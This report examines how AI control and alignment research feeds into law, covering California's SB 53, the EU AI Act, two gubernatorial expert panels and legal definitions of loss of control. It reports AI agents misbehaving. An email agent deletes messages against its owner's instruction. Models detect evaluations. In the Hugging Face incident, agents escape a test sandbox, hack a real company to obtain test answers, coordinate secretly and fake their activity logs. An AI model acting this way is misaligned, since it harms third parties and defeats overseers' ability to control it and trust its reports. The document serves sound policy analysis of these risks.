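# How academic research on controlling AI informs law and policy

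## Background: two research fields and their routes into law

Research on controlling AI is the branch of computer science that studies how people can keep AI systems doing what people want, monitor them, and correct or stop them when something goes wrong. Legal scholars approach the same problem through rules. They study what AI companies owe to other people, who pays for damage, and how far a government may restrict a dangerous technology. Lawmakers have begun to draw on both fields as they write more AI law. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the previous year's number, and enacted almost 150.

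Many of those bills concern deepfakes or biased software. Three other texts matter more for the control of advanced systems. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for high-risk ones, and leaves the rest largely unregulated. It also puts separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Its Code of Practice, from July 2025, explains how those developers can meet their duties, including the duty to evaluate the most advanced models for systemic risk, meaning the large-scale risk that such models create. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) to report critical safety incidents to the state and to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

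### What research on control studies

Computer scientists use the word "control" much as other engineers do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines it as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where necessary so that it behaves as people want. The research agenda, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, grew out of a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. "AI control" also names a narrower technical field, which aims to keep systems safe even when people cannot trust them.

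A small accident in February 2026 illustrates the problem that the wider research addresses. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had connected her personal email to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (software that plans and carries out tasks with little human involvement). She asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she agreed. It removed hundreds without her approval. In posts quoted by the Hindustan Times in *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue explained that the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's working memory. The software then compressed the earlier conversation to make room, and lost her instruction in the process. Orders to stop from her phone had no effect, so she ran to the computer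 and killed the processes by hand.

Alignment research studies whether a system does what people intend. Casper and colleagues split the problem into three tasks familiar to engineers: specifying the desired behaviour, validating that the specification meets people's real needs, and verifying that the finished system meets the specification. Yue's instruction was clear enough, but the system did not follow it, and her test inbox was too small to expose the fault.

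Yue could at least see the deletions as they happened. More capable models are harder to observe, because some of them now recognise when they are in an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. When Apollo Research, an outside testing group, examined Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it might be in a test that Apollo concluded its results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Developers also increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, so people observe the overseen systems less directly.

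The Tom's Hardware article *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports other users telling Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded command, "stop", which may be why her own wording did not stop it. Interruptibility, legibility (people can understand what the system is doing) and human oversight are three of the ten principles for AI agents that Casper and colleagues set out. They say the practices behind the ten vary widely in maturity, and that systems of many interacting agents are among the least understood. The most extreme concern in this area is loss of control, in which a system acts outside its developer's or operator's effective control.

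Casper and colleagues leave policy research out of their agenda, but they judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They also judge that better methods are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, which are matters lawyers work on.

### What legal scholars contribute

In August 2023 more than 20 legal scholars, policy experts and AI safety specialists met at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco to work out what law could add to AI safety. Arbel, Copus and colleagues (2024) published the resulting agenda as *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety*. They first ask what exactly counts as the "AI system" that a law regulates, and whether rules should apply to the engineer, the company or the system. They also ask which agencies have the technical knowledge to write and enforce safety rules, and who should be liable when an AI system with no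 human user causes harm. Several questions concern the limits that American constitutional law places on government. It protects speech, restricts how far one state may burden commerce with the others, and requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. An emergency order to shut down a model might count as such a taking.

Liability depends on a standard of care, which sets how careful a party has to be. Colorado's AI statute, as enacted in 2024, required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. Liability also depends on who should bear the cost of the harm. In tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, lawyers often look for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented the harm most cheaply. If Yue's agent had been working in an office, the candidates would have included the developer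 of the underlying model, the makers of OpenClaw, the employer, and the employee who relied on a chat message to restrain the agent.

Curl and Rozenshtein treat liability as part of a larger choice between ex ante rules, which impose duties before harm occurs, and ex post rules, which assign responsibility after it. They argue that prevention is most valuable where harm is fast or irreversible, but that it requires lawmakers to predict harms and can easily be too broad. Responding afterwards lets lawmakers learn from experience, but people are harmed in the meantime. They expect an effective regime to need both.

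Their larger aim is a map of AI policy, with three dimensions. The "why" is the harm that a law addresses, in six categories: disinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. The "where" is the party that the law targets. Seven stages run from chip makers through cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications and the platforms that support them, down to end users. The "how" consists of seven design factors:

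- whether to prevent harm or respond to it
- whether to strengthen defenders or weaken attackers
- the effect on concentration of power
- the bluntness of rules aimed at early stages, such as chips
- the feasibility of enforcement
- the least-cost avoider
- whether regulation is the right tool at all

The map helps separate laws that the press groups together. Reporters have described both Colorado's statute and SB 53 as landmark AI legislation, although the first deals with bias and the second with catastrophic risks from frontier models. However, the map has no separate category for AI systems that escape their operators' control, and it places SB 53 under security threats, beside phishing and chemical weapons.

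Some legal scholars also want to build legal principles into AI systems. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), by a team of lawyers and computer scientists, starts from the principal–agent problem, in which one person hands a task to another and cannot watch every step. Agency law requires an employee to follow instructions, sometimes to ask for clarification, and to respect limits on passing the job to someone else. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, also owes loyalty. The paper proposes using such structures in the design of AI systems, mainly because law has more legitimacy: legislatures make it in public, whereas companies write most of the documents that now steer AI models.

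They are also interested in the duty to give reasons. Officials must often justify their decisions, partly because the public cannot supervise them in real time, and the same duty might help people oversee AI systems whose workings they cannot follow. The obstacle, as the team acknowledges, is that current techniques for extracting explanations from these systems are often unreliable. They do not propose any of this as a substitute for regulating developers.

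### Two ideas of risk

Engineers usually mean by "risk" a combination of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites two sources for the idea: ISO/IEC Guide 51, the root of many international product-safety standards, and a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick, who broke a risk down into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. In the simplest version, one multiplies the probability P of each harmful event E by its severity s and adds up the results:

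expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Suppose that a company gives an AI agent access to its email, and that each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of sending a confidential message to the wrong person. If the agent takes 500 actions a day over 250 working days, the company should expect 1.25 leaks a year, and the chance of at least one is about 71%, assuming that the errors are independent. The per-action and annual figures are both correct, but in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) warn of "risk hacking", in which companies may choose whichever figure makes the risk look smaller. Companies can also do this by collecting little data, since a harm that nobody has recorded can be mistaken for one with zero probability.

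A lawyer looking at the same agent would ask who owes a duty to the people whose messages it reads, and whose rights are at stake. An employee who has written to the personnel office about an illness has a claim to privacy even if the average risk across the company is low. The lawyer would also ask which measures are proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains that in EU law a public measure must be suitable for a legitimate aim, necessary (meaning that no less restrictive measure would work equally well), and balanced, so that its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit. A ban on email agents would fail the necessity test if human approval of each outgoing message worked as well.

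The AI Act contains both ideas. Article 3(2) defines risk in nearly the same words as Guide 51, but the harms the Act covers include harms to fundamental rights, such as dignity, data protection and a fair trial. It is unclear how to multiply those harms by a probability. In its impact assessment for the Act, the European Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on the effects on fundamental rights. Courts occasionally do, as when an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad.

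In *The Developing Law of AI* (2023), Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, observed that early legal debate focused on what happens when a machine replaces a driver, a doctor or a judge. Regulators instead turned to risk regulation, familiar from environmental law, which tries to reduce harm across society in advance and accepts the remaining risk in exchange for the benefits. She explained that this approach appealed to them because AI harms are often widespread and hard to trace to a cause, and some are only risks of future harm, which makes lawsuits difficult.

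Kaminski objected that adopting this method also brought in its known faults. Harms that are hard to measure get less weight, so an agency examining facial recognition will tend to reduce its error rate and neglect the effect of constant surveillance. Regulators may treat unknown risks as zero, as some did with buried nuclear waste until fractures turned up in the rock. Technical language can hide value judgements, for example by turning a dispute about what is fair into one about which statistic to use. Kaminski also regretted the neglect of tort law, because lawsuits reveal hidden information and give regulators feedback.

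Gasiola and colleagues think rights and measurement can be reconciled. On their reading, the Act ranks harms first by severity and second by probability, then weighs the harm against the system's purpose and the burden of regulating it. The ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places fits this reading because, apart from some exceptions, it applies however unlikely harm is in a given case. The ban on software that infers emotions at work, which has medical and safety exceptions, also fits. Ranking meets part of Kaminski's objection, because nobody has to put a price on dignity, but it does not answer her point about who makes the value judgements. Gasiola and colleagues found no official method for calculating risk under the Act, and they concede that companies left to choose their own may classify their systems as less risky than they are.

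Mougan and colleagues apply the lawyers' test to evaluations of AI models. They compare evaluations by how much each reveals about a risk and how much it burdens the developer. An evaluation is suitable if it reveals at least a minimum amount about the risk, and necessary if no other evaluation reveals as much with less burden. The regulator then chooses among the evaluations that remain, and they accept that this still requires a value judgement.

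### Routes from research into law

Research travels into law by six main routes: papers, testimony, commissioned panels, drafting groups, technical standards and staff exchanges.

A paper can affect policy only if it reaches an official with the authority to act on it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is meant to help public bodies, whose responsibilities differ, decide where to spend limited resources. The Korea AI Safety Institute's mandate includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

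Researchers can testify before legislators or a court. *New Tools Move Faster Than New Rules* (Miller, 2024) describes a workshop where researchers and litigators compared their working practices. Litigators work to deadlines and must show that a defendant is responsible for a harm. Researchers count a finding as a result even when it undermines their hypothesis. One of the researchers, Amy Orben, struggled with the idea of serving as evidence when "my opinion might still move".

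Governments can also commission a panel to report on the state of knowledge. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in the UK did so, which led to a series of reports, most recently Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel, but the experts writing it had full discretion over the content. Such a panel can record disagreement, as the 2026 report does on the likelihood of loss of control.

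Researchers can work on the wording itself by joining drafting groups, as independent experts did for the EU's Code of Practice. The European AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, has also held workshops with outside evaluators. Mougan and colleagues' article came out of these workshops, and nine of its 22 authors worked at the Office.

Technical standards are a less visible route into law. In the draft AI Act that Kaminski examined, the Commission left the content of some duties to standards bodies. In the United States, Congress told the National Institute of Standards and Technology in 2020 to write a voluntary risk management framework for AI. The resemblance between Guide 51 and Article 3(2) suggests that engineers' wording can pass from standards into law. Kaminski's worry about hidden value judgements applies especially to standards, since few citizens follow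 the work of standards committees.

People move between research and government. Max Hasin, one of Mougan's co-authors, has affiliations with both the AI Office and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Rozenshtein advised the US Department of Justice on national security before becoming a law professor. The group of people involved is fairly small. Kolt and Rozenshtein both signed the 2024 agenda on law and AI safety, and Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore agenda, is also a co-author of the paper on legal alignment. When such documents agree, shared authors may be part of the reason, so a lawmaker should not count each one as a separate opinion.

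## California's two expert panels and the laws that followed

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk and asked a group of academics for advice. He signed a narrower law a year later. In September 2026 he asked a second group for advice on several measures from the vetoed bill. Both groups' recommendations are public, so readers can compare them with what the state did.

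### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of frontier models to write and follow safety protocols before training a model, and to build in a means of shutting it down. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, developers would also have had to assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. They would have been liable for catastrophic harms, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

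Newsom shared the goal of preventing catastrophes, but he objected that the bill amounted to a blanket restriction on every application of frontier AI, regardless of the context in which people used it. He also said that it did not suit the speed at which the technology was changing, and that it lacked evidence about what the systems could do and where they were heading. His veto message, which the Future of Privacy Forum quotes in *California's SB 53*, called for regulation "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

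### The first panel

Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He asked them to help the state develop an effective approach to generative AI, including guardrails against material risks. The three led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version on 17 June.

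*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors, who wrote as independent scholars and not for their universities or the state. Another 24 people reviewed the draft, including computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and law professors such as Lawrence Lessig and Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar. The report sets out eight principles that lawmakers could draw on, but takes no position on any bill.

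Newsom had asked for empirical analysis, and the group had to decide what evidence would count. Policymakers in medicine can often wait for randomised trials, but Bommasani and colleagues judged the science of AI evaluation too immature for that. They therefore also accepted modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and comparisons with other technologies. As an example, they noted that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. On this view, the absence of a past AI catastrophe does not justify inaction.

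Much of their evidence is historical. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative. The group concluded that companies often know most about the risks of their products, and that outsiders should check what they disclose. It called this approach "trust but verify" and added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

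A third case concerned timing. The internet's early designers built it for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, within a day compromised 5–10% of the machines connected to the internet. The student was prosecuted, but the underlying weaknesses remained and became more expensive to fix as the network grew.

These cases illustrate the risk of waiting, which is one side of what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may produce useless rules, but waiting may leave society unprepared. The group quoted that passage and added short examples of regulation that worked, such as seat belts and building codes. It did not test the risk of acting early with a full case study of a technology that early regulation had damaged.

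The group had stronger direct evidence about AI companies' secrecy than about the danger they posed. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on what they disclose, gave them an average of 34% for training data, 31% for risk mitigations and 15% for the downstream impact of their models. The group found the evidence for some risks, including loss of control, unclear but growing. It noted that this evidence had grown between the draft and final versions of its report, partly because new findings suggested that models can often detect when they are being evaluated. It recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines, and adopt measures that would produce more evidence.

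### SB 53 beside the report

When the draft appeared, KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) summarised it as advising lawmakers to make companies disclose risks, establish independent evaluation, protect whistleblowers, and consider a system for reporting harmful models to the government. SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, became law that September.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out without meaningful human oversight a cyberattack or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft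 if a person did it, or evading its developer's or user's control.

The words "single incident" limit what counts. If a model stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies, the thefts would total $2 billion but would probably count only if a court treated them as one incident. Biased hiring decisions would not count, however many there were.

The law requires developers it defines as large to publish their safety frameworks and to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek civil penalties. The table compares the law with the group's main recommendations.

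| Subject | The group's advice, June 2025 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure about data sources, safety practices, security, testing before release, and downstream impact | Published safety frameworks and transparency reports, mostly about safety, security and testing |
| Incident reporting | A government system that collects reports of harm, some mandatory and some voluntary | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent |
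| Whistleblowers | Protection that may reach beyond breaches of the law; whether to include contractors left open | Protection for employees who report certain risks or violations |
| Third-party assessment | "Essential", with legal protection for independent researchers | No mandatory assessment, and no such protection for researchers |

Some of the differences arose late in the legislative process. In July the bill covered contractors as well as employees (California Assembly, 2025). By September it covered only employees, and according to a later Assembly analysis, the bill had changed to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly, 2025).

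The July bill also let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. The group had advised lawmakers to ensure that thresholds could adapt as the technology changed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the final law instead has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes, which take effect only if the Legislature passes them.

The largest omission is independent assessment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law holds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group, which advocates stricter rules, also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

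SB 53 adopted the disclosure proposed in the 2025 report but left out the outside check. This omission affects the report's argument as well as its list of proposals. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from the tobacco case that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when evidence is available.

### Did the law build on the report?

Newsom has since said, in the preamble to *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), that SB 53 "built on the recommendations" of the first panel. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a 13-author Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, also traces SB 53's approach to the panel. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the 2025 report, and Ian Klaus and Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, worked on both. They know the history well, but they have an interest in the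 panel being credited for the law.

The documents support a weaker version of the claim. The order of events fits, three of the four main recommendations have counterparts in the law, and the Assembly committee's analysis quoted the same passage on the evidence dilemma the panel had used. Lawmakers and the panel clearly drew on a shared argument.

However, many of the ideas were older than the panel. Its report notes that SB 1047 would have made safety practices more transparent, and that companies had promised similar disclosures at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Legislators in Illinois and New York were also considering bills that combined published safety protocols with annual outside audits. CalCompute, the public computing cluster that SB 53 provides for, matches none of the panel's eight principles. The panel most plausibly contributed a justification that Newsom could accept, after he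 had rejected a bill with overlapping content for lack of evidence. It did not determine which provisions survived the negotiations.

### Four questions in September 2026

SB 53 took effect in 2026, and that September Newsom signed two laws that began to fill the gap it had left. SB 813 created a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that the state recognises as qualified to assess AI systems. AB 1405 set up a registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

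By then the evidence had changed too. On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26. Its preamble cites apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, as well as AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. In November the state sued OpenAI over one such attack. KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports the allegation that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

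The order gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on the technical feasibility and likely efficacy of changes to state law. It had to consult the Office of Emergency Services and national experts, and to cover at least four proposals:

- requiring large frontier developers to host IVOs in their laboratories for periodic audits and evaluations
- requiring independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file
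- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with an IVO checking regularly that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents

SB 1047 had included outside audits and a shutdown mechanism. Kuang (2026) observed in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that the governor was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

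Five days after the order, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers. Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of legal and regulatory systems for AI, had reviewed the first panel's draft in 2025. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, was acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under President Biden. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, had advised the US AI Safety Institute. Jason Goldman, a former product leader at Google and Twitter, was the first White House Chief Digital Officer. Nelson praised the order for addressing "not whether to govern AI, but how".

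The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November and runs to 85 pages. According to the official announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the Government Operations Agency developed it in consultation with the four experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The report is nevertheless often described as the experts' work.

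The agency answered all four questions in favour of stronger rules. It recommended that the state set baseline safety standards, which companies currently set for themselves, and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state would license the auditors. Developers would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency if they did not act. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organisation, lists further proposals, including cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. The first panel had left the question of contractors open in 2025, and legislators reversed their position on it between July and September of that year.

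The agency also went beyond the four questions and proposed giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. But it wrote, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." AI Special Session, a campaign that supports the rest of the report, disagrees with that sentence.

### How the two panels differ

The second report is much bolder than the first, partly because of its mandate. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes received an open request about generative AI as a whole, while the second group was given a list of proposals to examine, most already framed as requirements on companies. Experts who take on such a task usually already agree that some regulation is needed, so their agreement on that point is weaker evidence than it would be from a panel free to reject it.

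The first group also had much more time. It spent nearly nine months on its work, during which it published a draft, took comments and summarized the criticisms it received. Newsom gave the agency 59 days and named its advisers only 54 days before the deadline. That may be enough for questions of policy, but it is a short time to establish whether a kill switch would work on a model that resists it or has copied itself elsewhere.

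The two panels also drew on different disciplines. Two of the first panel's three leaders came from computing, and its senior advisers included the computer scientists Percy Liang and Dawn Song alongside the law professors Daniel Ho and Jonathan Zittrain. The second group was strongest in law, social science, political philosophy and public administration. None of the four is primarily a machine-learning researcher, although two of the order's questions, on auditing models and shutting them down, are largely technical. The governor's office promised that the group would consult leading technical researchers on AI safety.

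Because the first panel was independent, it could write as scholars do, setting out principles and open questions. The second set of recommendations came from an agency that works for the governor, and he used them as a legislative programme. CalMatters reports that he promoted them as a blueprint on a visit to Washington and that he is widely expected to run for president. This gives legislators a reason to ask how the experts reached each conclusion, though it does not make the advice wrong.

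The evidence also differs, so politics alone does not explain the boldness. In June 2025 the first panel described deceptive behaviour by models in tests as benign at the time but possibly a sign of future harm. By September 2026 agents had attacked real companies. Stronger measures are a reasonable response to this evidence, and the first panel had asked for a process in which early rules produce information that shapes later ones. Ziosi and colleagues take this view of SB 53 in their Carnegie report, calling the law a first step that should not be the last.

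Both reports focus mainly on severe risks from the most capable models. The first leaves out employment and the environmental effects of data centres, and the second does not cover discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, some of the second report's co-authors argue that once auditors learn to test for catastrophic risk, testing for other harms will be easier.

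### Has Newsom abandoned his own standard?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has accused Newsom of dropping his 2024 demand for evidence. It was criticising an earlier order, *Executive Order N-5-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which he signed in March 2026 and which covers the AI tools that the state buys and uses.

Under that order, companies that want state contracts must attest to their policies on matters such as "harmful bias" and "human autonomy". R Street objects that the order defines neither term and provides no empirical method of evaluating them, no threshold for compliance and no right of appeal. It adds that the order treats a program that summarises meeting notes the same as one that predicts crime, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for ignoring such differences. Unlike the order, SB 1047 went through hearings, public testimony and votes.

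Newsom does not appear to have replied. A defender could answer that a government may be choosier as a customer than as a regulator, because a company that dislikes the conditions can sell elsewhere. That does not address the complaint about undefined terms, which leave officials a good deal of discretion.

The charge fits the September order less well. In it, Newsom cited specific incidents and asked about feasibility and efficacy before proposing any mandate, which is closer to the approach he had said he wanted. His 2024 complaint about context is harder to reconcile with the November recommendations, which would apply baseline standards to frontier developers because of the models they build, regardless of how customers use those models, much as SB 1047 would have. The best argument for the change is that an agent can escape during testing, before it has any customers. Newsom has not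 said whether this is why he changed his mind.

### The draft bill

On 23 November Newsom announced that his administration had turned the recommendations into draft legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His term ends on 4 January 2027, and he told reporters that the next administration would get it done too but would take five or six months longer.

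The legislative calendar left Newsom little time to act. The old session ended on 30 November, and every pending bill died with it. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), the legislative expert Chris Micheli said that the new Legislature would meet for about two hours on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January, the day the new governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office. Micheli thought a special session in early December was unlikely.

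By 1 December Newsom had changed his approach. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that he planned another executive order for the following week, so that agencies could prepare for laws not yet passed. He said that four lawmakers, whom he did not name, had drafted bills based on the November report. Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill to pace AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed one that would set safety standards and require evaluations. As of 5 December none of these proposals was law.

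Becerra has called the report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin, a podcaster who campaigns for the plan, points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that this list omits the cap on recursive self-improvement. He also expects companies to challenge a law in court on grounds of free speech, due process and California's reach beyond its borders.

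When any rules take effect will depend on how lawmakers pass them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure takes effect as soon as the governor signs it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses, where Democrats now hold more than two-thirds of the seats. Under the state constitution, laws passed in a special session usually take effect on the 91st day after the session adjourns. This matches Wiblin's estimate of about three months, whereas CalMatters describes such laws as immediate.

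## Defining loss of control in legal text

In a September 2026 order, Newsom asked how California could make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Companies can report such incidents only if they can recognise them, but researchers had not agreed on what loss of control means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing group Apollo Research, found that definitions differed on how capable the AI system has to be, whether people lose control or only oversight, and whether they can regain it. Definitions from older industries were little help because they did not cover a system that acts on its own. In car safety, the term can mean a vehicle turning off the path its driver intended, in aviation an aircraft leaving its flight path, and in cybersecurity someone gaining access to personal data.

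Researchers can work with a loose definition of loss of control, and Stix and colleagues warn that the boundaries they draw are inexact. A law that attaches a deadline and a fine to the term needs a more precise definition, because a company's lawyers have to decide within days whether the duty applies, and a judge may later have to review their decision.

### Three legal wordings

The first California panel helped to carry the concept into state law. In the opening findings of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers name the panel and its report, and they list loss of control among the possible catastrophic malfunctions of advanced systems. The operative part of SB 53 uses the phrase but does not define it. Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

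- someone copies, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without permission, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- "loss of control of a frontier model" causes death or bodily injury
- a model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" that the developer has in place

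The deception clause also requires that the behaviour occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and that it show a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes evading a developer's control, but only as one possible cause of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

The EU Code of Practice defines loss of control as a type of systemic risk, the risk from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Loss of control can meet this definition without anyone being hurt. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) quotes the rest of the passage, which lists possible sources such as deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals.

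Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, define loss of control more broadly in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely such a loss is. An AI system would meet their definition if it acted against its instructions or programming, broke rules that people set for it, changed its safety limits without permission, went beyond its intended scope, pursued unintended goals, undermined oversight or shutdown, or behaved unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity".

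| Legal text | What happens to control | Harm | Deception | Purpose of the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, loss-of-control clause | Lost, in a sense the law leaves undefined | Death or bodily injury | Not needed | Report to the state |
| SB 53, deception clause | The model subverts controls or monitoring | None yet, but a materially higher catastrophic risk | Required | Report to the state |
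| EU Code of Practice | People cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down the model | Not needed | One possible cause | Risk assessment and mitigation by the developer |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Any of seven behaviours | Mentioned only in the last of the seven | Not needed | Federal evaluation |

Read literally, the senators' definition covers a chatbot that answers in English after a user has asked for French. That breadth would be a serious fault in a reporting law, but it matters less in a federal testing programme, where officials can choose which scenarios to test.

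### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and placed the AI agents in an isolated environment with no internet access. Without being told to, the agents found a way out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answers to the test.

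IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's own reconstruction of the intrusion. The company's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, and the activity inside its systems lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents accessed five customer datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test, and Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' material. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

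In August, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they left notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack. Some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators saw only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

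### Did SB 53 require a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody died or was injured in the hack, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), who work on law and policy at the Institute for Law & AI, examined the clause's conditions one by one in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, published within weeks of the hack.

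Arnold and Llerena first ask whether the agents deceived OpenAI. One could call it deception to pass a developer's test with stolen answers, or say that the agents used every available means to solve the task. In July, Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The faked logs make deception easier to argue, although a company could still reply that the law does not define the word.

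The next condition concerns testing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena doubt this, and the law's wording supports them. The exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill and had not planned for an attack on a real company.

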